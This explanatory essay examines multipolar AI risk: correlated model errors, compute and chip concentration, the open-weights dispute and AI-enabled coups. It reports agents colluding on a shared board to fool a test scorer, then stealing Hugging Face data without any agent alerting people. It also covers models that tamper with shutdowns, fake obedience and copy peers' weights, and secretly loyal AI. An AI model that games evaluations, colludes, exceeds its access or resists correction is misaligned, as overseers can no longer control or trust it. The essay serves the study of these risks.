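Reality is probably somewhere in between. In the table, a common cause sometimes decides the outcome for all five AIs at once, and otherwise each turns out well or badly independently. The probability that the common cause decides equals the correlation between any two of the AIs. The last column uses the 10 percent chance of alignment from a thought experiment in *The Polarity Problem*.

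| Correlation | At least one of five aligned, if each has a 50% chance | The same, if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

One aligned AI can raise the alarm, but it would lose a fight against four equally strong ones working together. If people need three of the five to be aligned, independence is less useful. When each AI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, the probability of getting three or more is 50 percent whether the chances are independent or perfectly correlated. Independence raises that probability from 70 to 84 percent when each AI has a 70 percent chance, but lowers it from 30 to 16 percent when each has a 30 percent chance.

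This makes it harder to decide whether companies should share their alignment methods. Suppose there are five AIs, and sharing raises each one's chance of being aligned from 50 to 70 percent but makes them all succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one aligned AI falls from 97 to 70 percent, while the chance of an aligned majority rises from 50 to 70 percent. Sharing is better if people expect a fight, but worse if a single honest AI could give them enough warning to prevent one.

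### How alike today's models are

Nobody has measured the correlation in alignment between companies' models, but several researchers have measured whether the models make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and was highest, at 0.82, between GPT-4o and Claude. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, the average was 0.78. Earlier research on other questions typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people forecasting the same events. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. The three models together were therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters,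 while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

Better models seem to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to choose the same wrong answers more often than weaker ones. Models with shared characteristics also agreed more, but some of the agreement was hard to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in all 14 subjects of a large knowledge test. If this trend continues, the most capable AIs, which matter most for a balance of power, will also be the least independent of each other.

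A smaller comparison gives weaker support. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions. The models were often confident when they shared a wrong answer. But GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong on very few questions, and their tendency to choose the same wrong option was not statistically significant. With four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time.

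These numbers also depend on the definition. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 12 and give the same wrong answer on nine of those, so they agree on 75 percent of the questions both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the nine by all 28 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 32 percent. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether one AI could catch another's mistakes, because it includes the cases where only one was wrong.

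Similar mistakes suggest that companies' data and methods overlap enough to give their models a common flaw. They do not prove that the models have similar goals, since two AIs with different goals could misunderstand the same chemistry question. Demski added that material in the training data can make one company's AI behave like another's. A developer that trains its model on a competitor's answers might copy bad behavior along with useful skills. Similar AIs may also predict each other more easily, and so cooperate without exchanging many messages.

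### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AIs acting together without permission is the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

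OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to get a secret code from a program by using one particular flaw, which was impossible in roughly 30 to 40 percent of the exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise found that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 others were posting. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board two days before, and its agents had used such boards during training since May.

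The agents quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the exercises. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

One agent with an especially large budget organised much of this work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

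On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet and shared them. The agents hoped records stored on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join in. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. In total, about 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

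Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, rather than steal answers. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and taking power from people was not among those listed. Still, it is worrying that hundreds of agents attacked a company over something as trivial as passing a test.

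Some agents helped the group by running experiments that might end their own runs or make them fail, and recruiters pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. Many volunteers already thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. One agent cancelled its experiment minutes before the end because the risk to its own exercise was too high. The group was sometimes disorganised. Agents overwrote each other's work, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

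The agents restrained each other a little. One asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another refused because this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Most recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One justified this in its reasoning by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

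None of the agents told a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the probability of no reports would be about six in a million. The true chance was therefore far lower, or the agents' choices were far from independent, and in either case the 1,200 similar agents did not provide 1,200 separate safeguards.

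Most of the conditions that Drexler thinks prevent collusion were missing.

| Collusion is harder when | In the July attack |
|---|---|
| It needs many participants | About 700 joined, but a few made the main breakthroughs |
| One defector can ruin it | A report might have stopped it, but no agent made one |
| The systems are different | About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one model |
| Communication is limited | They could all read and post on the same board |
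| Each system makes one decision and keeps no history | Many ran for days and passed on their notes |
| They know little about their common situation | The board told newcomers what the others were doing |

The attack is therefore weak evidence against a carefully designed system of AI critics. But OpenAI had tried to limit communication and failed, and any plan that keeps AIs apart also depends on containment.

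It is even weaker evidence about how AIs from rival companies would behave. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the only other model known to have taken part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also from OpenAI. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders so readily. They also had no reason to compete, because one agent could pass without making another fail. Two companies' AIs competing for the same computers would have a conflict of interest.

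### Would one AI switch off another?

A balance of power needs AIs willing to stop other AIs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that many current models resist this. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one of the tests, in which a fictional company ordered Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Obeying would have shut down another AI, which no one had asked Gemini to protect.

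The paper names eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers that protected other models. They deliberately made errors, changed settings to prevent a shutdown, pretended to be obedient, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. *Berkeley Study*, a short news item, reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with a shutdown 99.7 percent of the time. This figure is second-hand and covers one model and one kind of behaviour, so it shouldn't be generalised to other models or behaviours.

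The researchers are not sure why this happens. Fortune (2026) reports that the models may be copying human protectiveness from their training data, or may have a general reluctance to harm other agents, perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". Neither explanation requires the AIs to make a deal, so rewarding AIs for reporting each other might not be enough to prevent this behavior. But a model that refuses to delete a harmless AI for a fictional company might still obey an order to stop one that is attacking people.

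The Hugging Face investigation also happened to test whether AIs would check each other. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search them. Copies of the same model had joined the attack without reporting it, but these agents helped expose it because the investigators had given them that job. This supports Drexler's view that roles matter.

But the inspectors were not very good. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies, but weren't confident that they would have caught one. They also worried that reading about so much collusion might encourage the inspectors to collude. A model from another company would have been safer, if it did not share the same tendencies.

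### A test across companies

In the most useful experiment, models from several companies would work together on a realistic task. One model would secretly propose a plan that breaks the rules and benefits all the AIs. Researchers would record whether the other models join in, refuse, report the plan or try to stop it.

Tests of whether AIs would check each other would have to vary a few things separately. The AI proposing the plan could be a copy of the same model, a different model from the same company, or a rival's model. In some runs the AIs would have an easy way to alert a person, and in others they would also be rewarded for doing so. The plan should sometimes help one AI at another's expense, which the July attack did not. Diversity is a real safeguard if models report rivals much more often than copies of themselves, but if the rates are about the same, people should put little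 faith in having many developers.

The researchers would need many runs. If no model reports the plan in 300 independent runs, the true reporting rate is probably below 1 percent, but 30 such runs would only suggest a rate below about 10 percent. The models must also believe the situation is real, because a model that suspects a test may report the plan to look good.

Even a good result would apply only to AIs of roughly the tested ability. Researchers could test Yudkowsky's argument by letting models inspect each other's weights and seeing whether this helps them predict which models will keep a promise. If successive models get better at this while people do not, a plan that plays AIs off against each other will become less reliable.

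## Who holds power when AI capability is widely spread?

Even when AIs check each other, someone still controls them, and spreading AI to more people doesn't necessarily give those people a say in what it does. In *Balance of power*, Buterin argues that companies can now let many people use a product without letting them inspect or change it. A farmer who bought a tractor fifty years ago could take it apart, repair it and copy the parts, but a subscriber to a closed AI model can't see why its answers changed overnight or stop the company from ending the service.

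### What spreads and what stays behind

The word "diffusion" covers at least six different things, and people can have some of them without the others.

| What someone has | What they can do with it | Who can still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a closed model | Get work done | The developer, its cloud provider and their governments |
| A copy of the weights | Run, study and modify that version | Whoever controls the chips it runs on |
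| The ability to train a successor | Keep up as models improve | Chip suppliers, and developers whose models they learn from |
| Compute | Run more copies and larger experiments | The owner, if they rent it, or the supplier, if they need more |
| Customers and data | Earn money and learn where the model fails | Customers who leave |
| Legal power over access | Cut other people off | Courts and legislatures |

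Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the second item on this list, but not the third. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models need not publish their training data, full code or training process. A business that has downloaded last year's best open model can keep using it indefinitely, but it falls behind whenever someone releases a better one.

Developers can also sell access to a model while making it harder for customers to build a rival. One cheap way to build a rival is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Claude Fable 5 at first redirected suspected distillation requests to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Zhou's *Washington Is Not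 Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic added more protections in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning.

Developers can also keep their customers' data. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which helps it catch misuse, whereas a company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini advises companies to hold on to what their best staff know and the corrections they make to an AI's work. He thinks this knowledge will be easier to defend than any particular model.

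### The same model on a thousand chips and on a million

Suppose two organisations download the same open-weight model. One has 1,000 chips and the other has 1,000,000, and each chip runs one copy. Every copy is equally capable, so both organisations would get the same score on a test, but the one with more chips can do a thousand times as much work.

Checking a huge amount of software for security flaws might take a million hours of AI work. The smaller organisation would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, while the larger would need one hour. If finding a particular flaw depends on luck, and each copy of the AI has a one-in-a-million chance per hour, the smaller organisation has about a 2 percent chance of finding it within a day, while the larger is practically certain to.

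Extra chips help less when some of the work can't be divided. If a job takes a smaller organisation 1,000 hours of work that can be divided and ten hours of steps that must be done in order, an organisation with a thousand times as many chips finishes it in 11 hours instead of 1,010, about 92 times as fast. Extra copies may also repeat each other's work, and many projects have to wait for a laboratory or for permission. A thousand times as many chips therefore brings less than a thousand times as much power, though the advantage can still be very large.

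The difference in chips matters most for building the next model. If the larger organisation can train one in a month with all its chips, a smaller one with a thousandth as many would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. In practice, it would have to wait for somebody else to publish one. A thousand small organisations could match the large one by pooling their chips, but they would have to agree on what to build and connect machines in a thousand different places.

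Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. Someone who owned 1,000 H100s throughout that period would have fallen from about 1 percent of OpenAI's computing power to less than 0.06 percent. Better open models would have made those 1,000 chips more useful, but OpenAI's models were improving too.

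### Five model makers and one chip supplier

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score.

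Suppose five model makers each have 20 percent of their market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is then 5 × 20², or 2,000. American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as "highly concentrated", so this market qualifies even though customers can choose among five suppliers.

Suppose all five depend on a chip supplier that has 80 percent of the chip market. That supplier adds 80², or 6,400, to the index for chips. The total is 6,800 if a single competitor has the other 20 percent, and 6,420 if twenty competitors have 1 percent each. Either way, the chip market is about as concentrated as a market with one and a half equal-sized companies.

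If five equally matched AI companies depend on one chip supplier, that supplier has power over all of them. It could decide which company grows fastest, or raise its prices until it took most of their profits. A government with authority over the supplier could do the same. The objection that a joint slowdown would create a cartel is about collusion among the five companies and doesn't address their shared dependence on the supplier.

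A chip supplier's power over an AI company takes effect slowly, because the chips it has already delivered keep running. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. A company that expected to grow at that rate but received no chips for a year would end the year with a quarter of the compute it had planned. Its customers might notice nothing at first, but its next model would probably be late or weaker than its rivals'.

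### Who has the chips and the money

The real chip market is close to the example. In February, the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80 percent. MUFG also published estimates of compute by country, credited to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The table shows these alongside Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers, whose shares are much more even.

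| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia over 80% | Over 6,400 |
| Frontier compute, by country | United States 75%, China 15% | About 5,900 |
| Compute used by five leading developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 10% | About 2,200 |

The last row compares the five only with each other and uses rough estimates. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

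Several of these developers do not own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mostly from these companies. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while its AI business develops Grok. Suppliers want the rent and have signed contracts, so they are unlikely to cut off a customer in normal times. They might do so if they thought the customer was about to gain a decisive advantage. Whether that would be a useful check or a dangerous power depends on whether they had judged the situation correctly.

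Google depends on Nvidia less than the others do. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25 percent of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of this comes from chips it designed itself. Google's own chips therefore make up about 19 percent of that total, and Google could keep adding more of them without Nvidia.

Nvidia is still by far the largest supplier. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* put its profit for the quarter at $65.3 billion. By comparison, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in all of 2026. Nvidia has also promised its own suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Recent increases came mainly from long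 contracts for memory, which may make it harder for competing chipmakers to get enough.

But Nvidia's customers are becoming more varied. The biggest cloud companies accounted for 56 percent of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, down from about 69 percent a year earlier, because sales to everyone else almost tripled. These figures probably overstate the change, since some of the other buyers are smaller cloud companies that may rent the chips to the same few developers.

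Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* argues that most AI chips also do other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The five developers used about 6.1 million of them at the end of 2025, or 40 percent at most, and OpenAI used less than 12 percent. No developer's share of chips is close to that of the leader in the earlier coalition example, which had 40 percent of everything. If everybody else could switch their chips to defence, they would have far more than any one developer. But five companies own the buildings that hold most of those chips, so "everybody else" is partly the same few companies.

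People can use AI without owning any of this. OpenAI alone has around a billion users. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper than OpenAI's or Anthropic's and good enough for many jobs. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi.

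### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every customer. The company had received a US export-control order at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

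Customers would have found it just as hard to separate users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a business might have built Fable into internal tools or into agents that send it requests automatically. A foreign employee could then cause a violation without knowingly using the model.

The government acted after Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Customers got Fable back on 1 July. No government had suspended general access to an AI model before.

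Customers who had paid for the product and broken no rules lost access to it for 19 days. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers would have been unaffected. The Stimson Center thinks other countries learned from the episode that the United States could withdraw American AI at will. It also thinks some of them may turn to Chinese AI instead.

Anthropic had already clashed with the government in February. It refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. The Stimson Center considers it reasonable to ask whether politics influenced the June order, though it offers no proof. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent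 process with a basis in law. Without such a process, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government is blocking a model for safety reasons or to punish the company.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

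In November the Trump administration introduced new rules on remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been using in Southeast Asian data centres (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). Open weights don't protect against such rules. Moonshot has the weights of its own Kimi model, but it could still lose any foreign chips it rents to train a successor.

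### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, some American officials reportedly wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI.

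The companies argued that keeping models closed does not by itself make them safe, since closed models can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. The letter also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. Some signatories had a commercial interest in this position, because Nvidia and the cloud companies can earn money when people run a model, whoever made it.

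Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Amodei published Anthropic's position, which was less hostile to open weights than many people had assumed. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought a ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer. Criminals would ignore it, and so would an army that had trained its own model in secret. He supported three other measures:

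- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
- Act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not ahead of them.
- Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

These measures would also help Anthropic, since the first two would hold back its Chinese competitors.

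Amodei's main worry about open weights is that nobody can withdraw them. If a closed model turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer can add safeguards or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June over a much smaller problem. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and thinks export controls can still help, but only in certain places. Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might soon help people turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

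A month earlier, the Stimson Center had argued the opposite. It said restricted releases and export controls give a few companies and US agencies control over who benefits from AI, and use up money and attention that should go to better defences. It noted that the Trump administration wanted to cut $700 million from the main civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also cited the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. If he is right, anyone will be able to download a model as good as Mythos within a year, and restrictions only postpone the problem. The Stimson Center accepted that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right.

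Catalini is more worried about the economy. He thinks the power to decide who may use the best AI is too great for any company or administration. If one had that power, businesses would succeed through influence and access instead of talent and effort, and he fears a long-lasting "intelligence caste system".

Nobody can recall open weights, which protects users against an arbitrary shutdown like the one in June but also makes a dangerous release permanent. The protection clearly matters more for a model that answers customers' questions about a holiday booking, while the permanence matters much more for one that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. The Stimson Center's call for better defences is convincing for computer networks, where a few months' warning can help a great deal, but not for engineered diseases, because six to nine months is far too short for most countries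 to prepare for one.

Publishing a model's weights takes away the developer's power over that version of the model, but the same owners keep the chips. Supporters of open weights therefore also expect too much if they think publication will break up concentrated power. Buterin's proposals to mandate sharing would have the same limit unless they also covered compute.

Tests before release could settle part of the dispute by showing which models are too dangerous to publish. They matter more for open models than for closed ones, because no one can stop an open model after its release. Yet the White House's voluntary testing framework covers closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight ones, Xinhua reported in August. This may do little harm while open models remain weaker, and officials could still include them if they improve. NDTV reported in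 November that the administration had not restricted Chinese open models but was considering a milder rule that would require companies using them to say so on their websites.

### Seizing a state with AI

Whoever has the most chips and the newest models might also try to take political power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group or even one person could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The paper considers AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, planning and designing weapons. They think company executives, heads of state and military officials are most likely to try.

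A leader could openly make AI loyal to himself. Forethought imagines a government that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots might then carry out his illegal orders. Once AI also does the work of officials and ordinary workers, strikes and mass resignations would no longer put much pressure on him.

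An AI's loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might instruct the AIs that do his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and years later some of these might run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they get a chance to act. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a leading model would also have taken a lot of work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but automated research would remove many of those colleagues.

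A third method is to keep the best AI away from everybody else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive who gives himself and a few trusted researchers unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without oversight, they gradually start using it for their own ends. Such a group could design new weapons, hack into the army's robots, or look for weaknesses in the constitution.

The group would have an enormous AI workforce. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one company's AI could do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even 5 million is a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work full-time in research and development worldwide. The group might not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the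 plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulation in its own favour. It might then keep its advantage even after competitors caught up technically.

### Would more developers prevent a coup?

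Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if a single project builds all the frontier AI, but still serious if several companies are about equally capable. How much having several companies reduces the risk depends on the plotters' methods.

Having several comparable AI companies helps most against secret loyalties. Suppose an army buys equal numbers of robots from five companies, and one company's robots are secretly loyal to its chief executive. He commands 20 percent of the robots, and a competitor's AI might have exposed the loyalty during inspection. If his company had supplied 60 percent, he might win before anybody organised a response. Inspection would also be much less reliable if his company were so far ahead that nobody else could understand its models. Even with five equal suppliers, the other 80 percent of the robots protect the state only if somebody orders them to fight in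 time.

Competition protects less against executives who keep the best AI for themselves. Several companies with unreleased models could restrain one another, but parliament and the courts would have to rely on whichever company was willing to help.

Having more developers may even make it harder to restrain a head of state. A president who wants obedient military AI needs only one supplier to agree. If each company independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing, the president has a 30 percent chance of finding a supplier when there is one company and about an 83 percent chance when there are five. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, but a refusal achieves little if the government can get the same thing from a competitor.

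Having more developers also puts more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose the leaders of each developer have a 2 percent chance of attempting one, and an attempt succeeds half the time if there is only one developer. The risk of a successful coup is then 1 percent. Five developers would make five times as many attempts on average, so the total risk falls only if competition cuts the success rate below 10 percent. The total risk would be about 0.5 percent at a 5 percent success rate and about 2 percent at a 20 percent success rate. Five evenly matched companies that inspect each other's work might bring the success rate below 10 percent, but one giant and four small competitors probably wouldn't.

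Forethought therefore recommends other safeguards in addition to having several developers. AI companies would train their models to refuse to help with coups, check the models for secret loyalties, and secure them even against the companies' own senior executives. They would also give several independent groups access to their latest capabilities. Governments would buy military AI from more than one provider and make sure that no one person commanded enough of it to take over.

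A powerful leader could abolish some of these rules on the way to a coup. Forethought hopes that leaders will accept the rules now, while none of them knows who would otherwise end up in charge. People could also lose influence over their lives without any owner gaining it, which would be harder to guard against than a coup. A coup needs plotters with access to very capable AI, so auditors can start by checking what a fairly small number of executives and officials use it for.

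## Could people lose power even if no single AI wins?

People could lose their influence without a coup, a war or a runaway AI. Suppose thousands of AIs keep one another in check, and each obeys the law and does what its owner asks. Companies would still replace workers with AI wherever it was cheaper, and governments could do the same with officials and soldiers. Eventually, hardly anything might depend on ordinary people, so those in charge would have little reason to listen to them.

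*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that people could lose power even if no single AI wins. It argues that people keep institutions serving their interests in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because economies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly follow the rules voluntarily. An institution that treats people too badly therefore eventually gets into trouble. Even the worst regimes in history depended on people, which put some limit on the harm those regimes could do. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

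### Losing leverage one institution at a time

In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work instead, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and AI may also make more of the decisions about what to buy and build.

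A company that wanted to keep its human staff would find it hard, because it can copy an AI worker almost immediately but has to wait years for a person to learn a profession. It also pays payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AIs. Students may stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and make them more likely to switch to AI. The change might not look alarming at first. In one simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

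People's loss of power could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even what they need to live. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable even while entertainment is nearly free.

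Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually disappeared with them. AIs can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could in principle keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. The harm was trivial, but the character spread partly because AIs could easily reproduce it.

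States might change the most. Many governments extended schooling and the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax, 70 of them from workers. If half the workers go on strike and pay nothing, the government loses 35 percent of its income and has to negotiate. Years later it raises 200 units, mostly from AI companies and only 10 from workers. The same strike now costs it 2.5 percent of its income, so it can ignore the workers even though they still have the right to strike.

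When people lose power in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. A government that can influence what its citizens read and believe can make it harder for them to organise. Each success gives the winners more money or power for the next dispute.

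The weakest step in the argument may be the claim that people who lose leverage will also lose their rights. Oil states are a partial test, because their governments can live on oil money instead of taxing citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, though other researchers have disputed this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore last even after a government loses some of the need for its citizens that helped create them. But Norway still needs its workers, and no country has yet managed with almost none.

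### Companies that no longer need customers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, imagines how people could lose power even if no single AI wins. Several companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. The software becomes so good that customers let it run whole departments, and then entire businesses. The most automated businesses negotiate and build fastest, so they take work from the others. Mining, construction, power and manufacturing companies start to trade mainly with each other, until together they can make almost everything they need. Critch calls this group a "production web".

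Shareholders do very well at first, but the companies' actions soon become too fast and complex for their boards or regulators to follow. People eventually realise that the companies are using up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

No AI in this story attacks anyone or plots with the others. If one company refused to automate, a competitor would take its customers and the process would continue. Critch therefore thinks people need to look at what the AIs produce together, as well as checking each one separately.

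Even if each AI served its owners loyally and warned them before the oxygen ran out, the warning might not help. Suppose 1,000 companies could each earn $10 million by doing $50 million of damage, which all the companies' owners share equally. Each company's owners bear only $50,000 of the damage their own company does, so a loyal AI would advise them to go ahead. If all 1,000 companies do so, each group of owners gains $10 million and loses $50 million. Ordinary pollution works the same way, and governments control it with laws. Critch's story is frightening mainly because nobody is left who can enforce such a law.

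Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives a similar example in *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published as his own view. He imagines a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts and manage its money better than competing firms where people work with AI. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to "take their hands off the wheel". The owners might stay rich, at least for a time, but they would no longer make the decisions.

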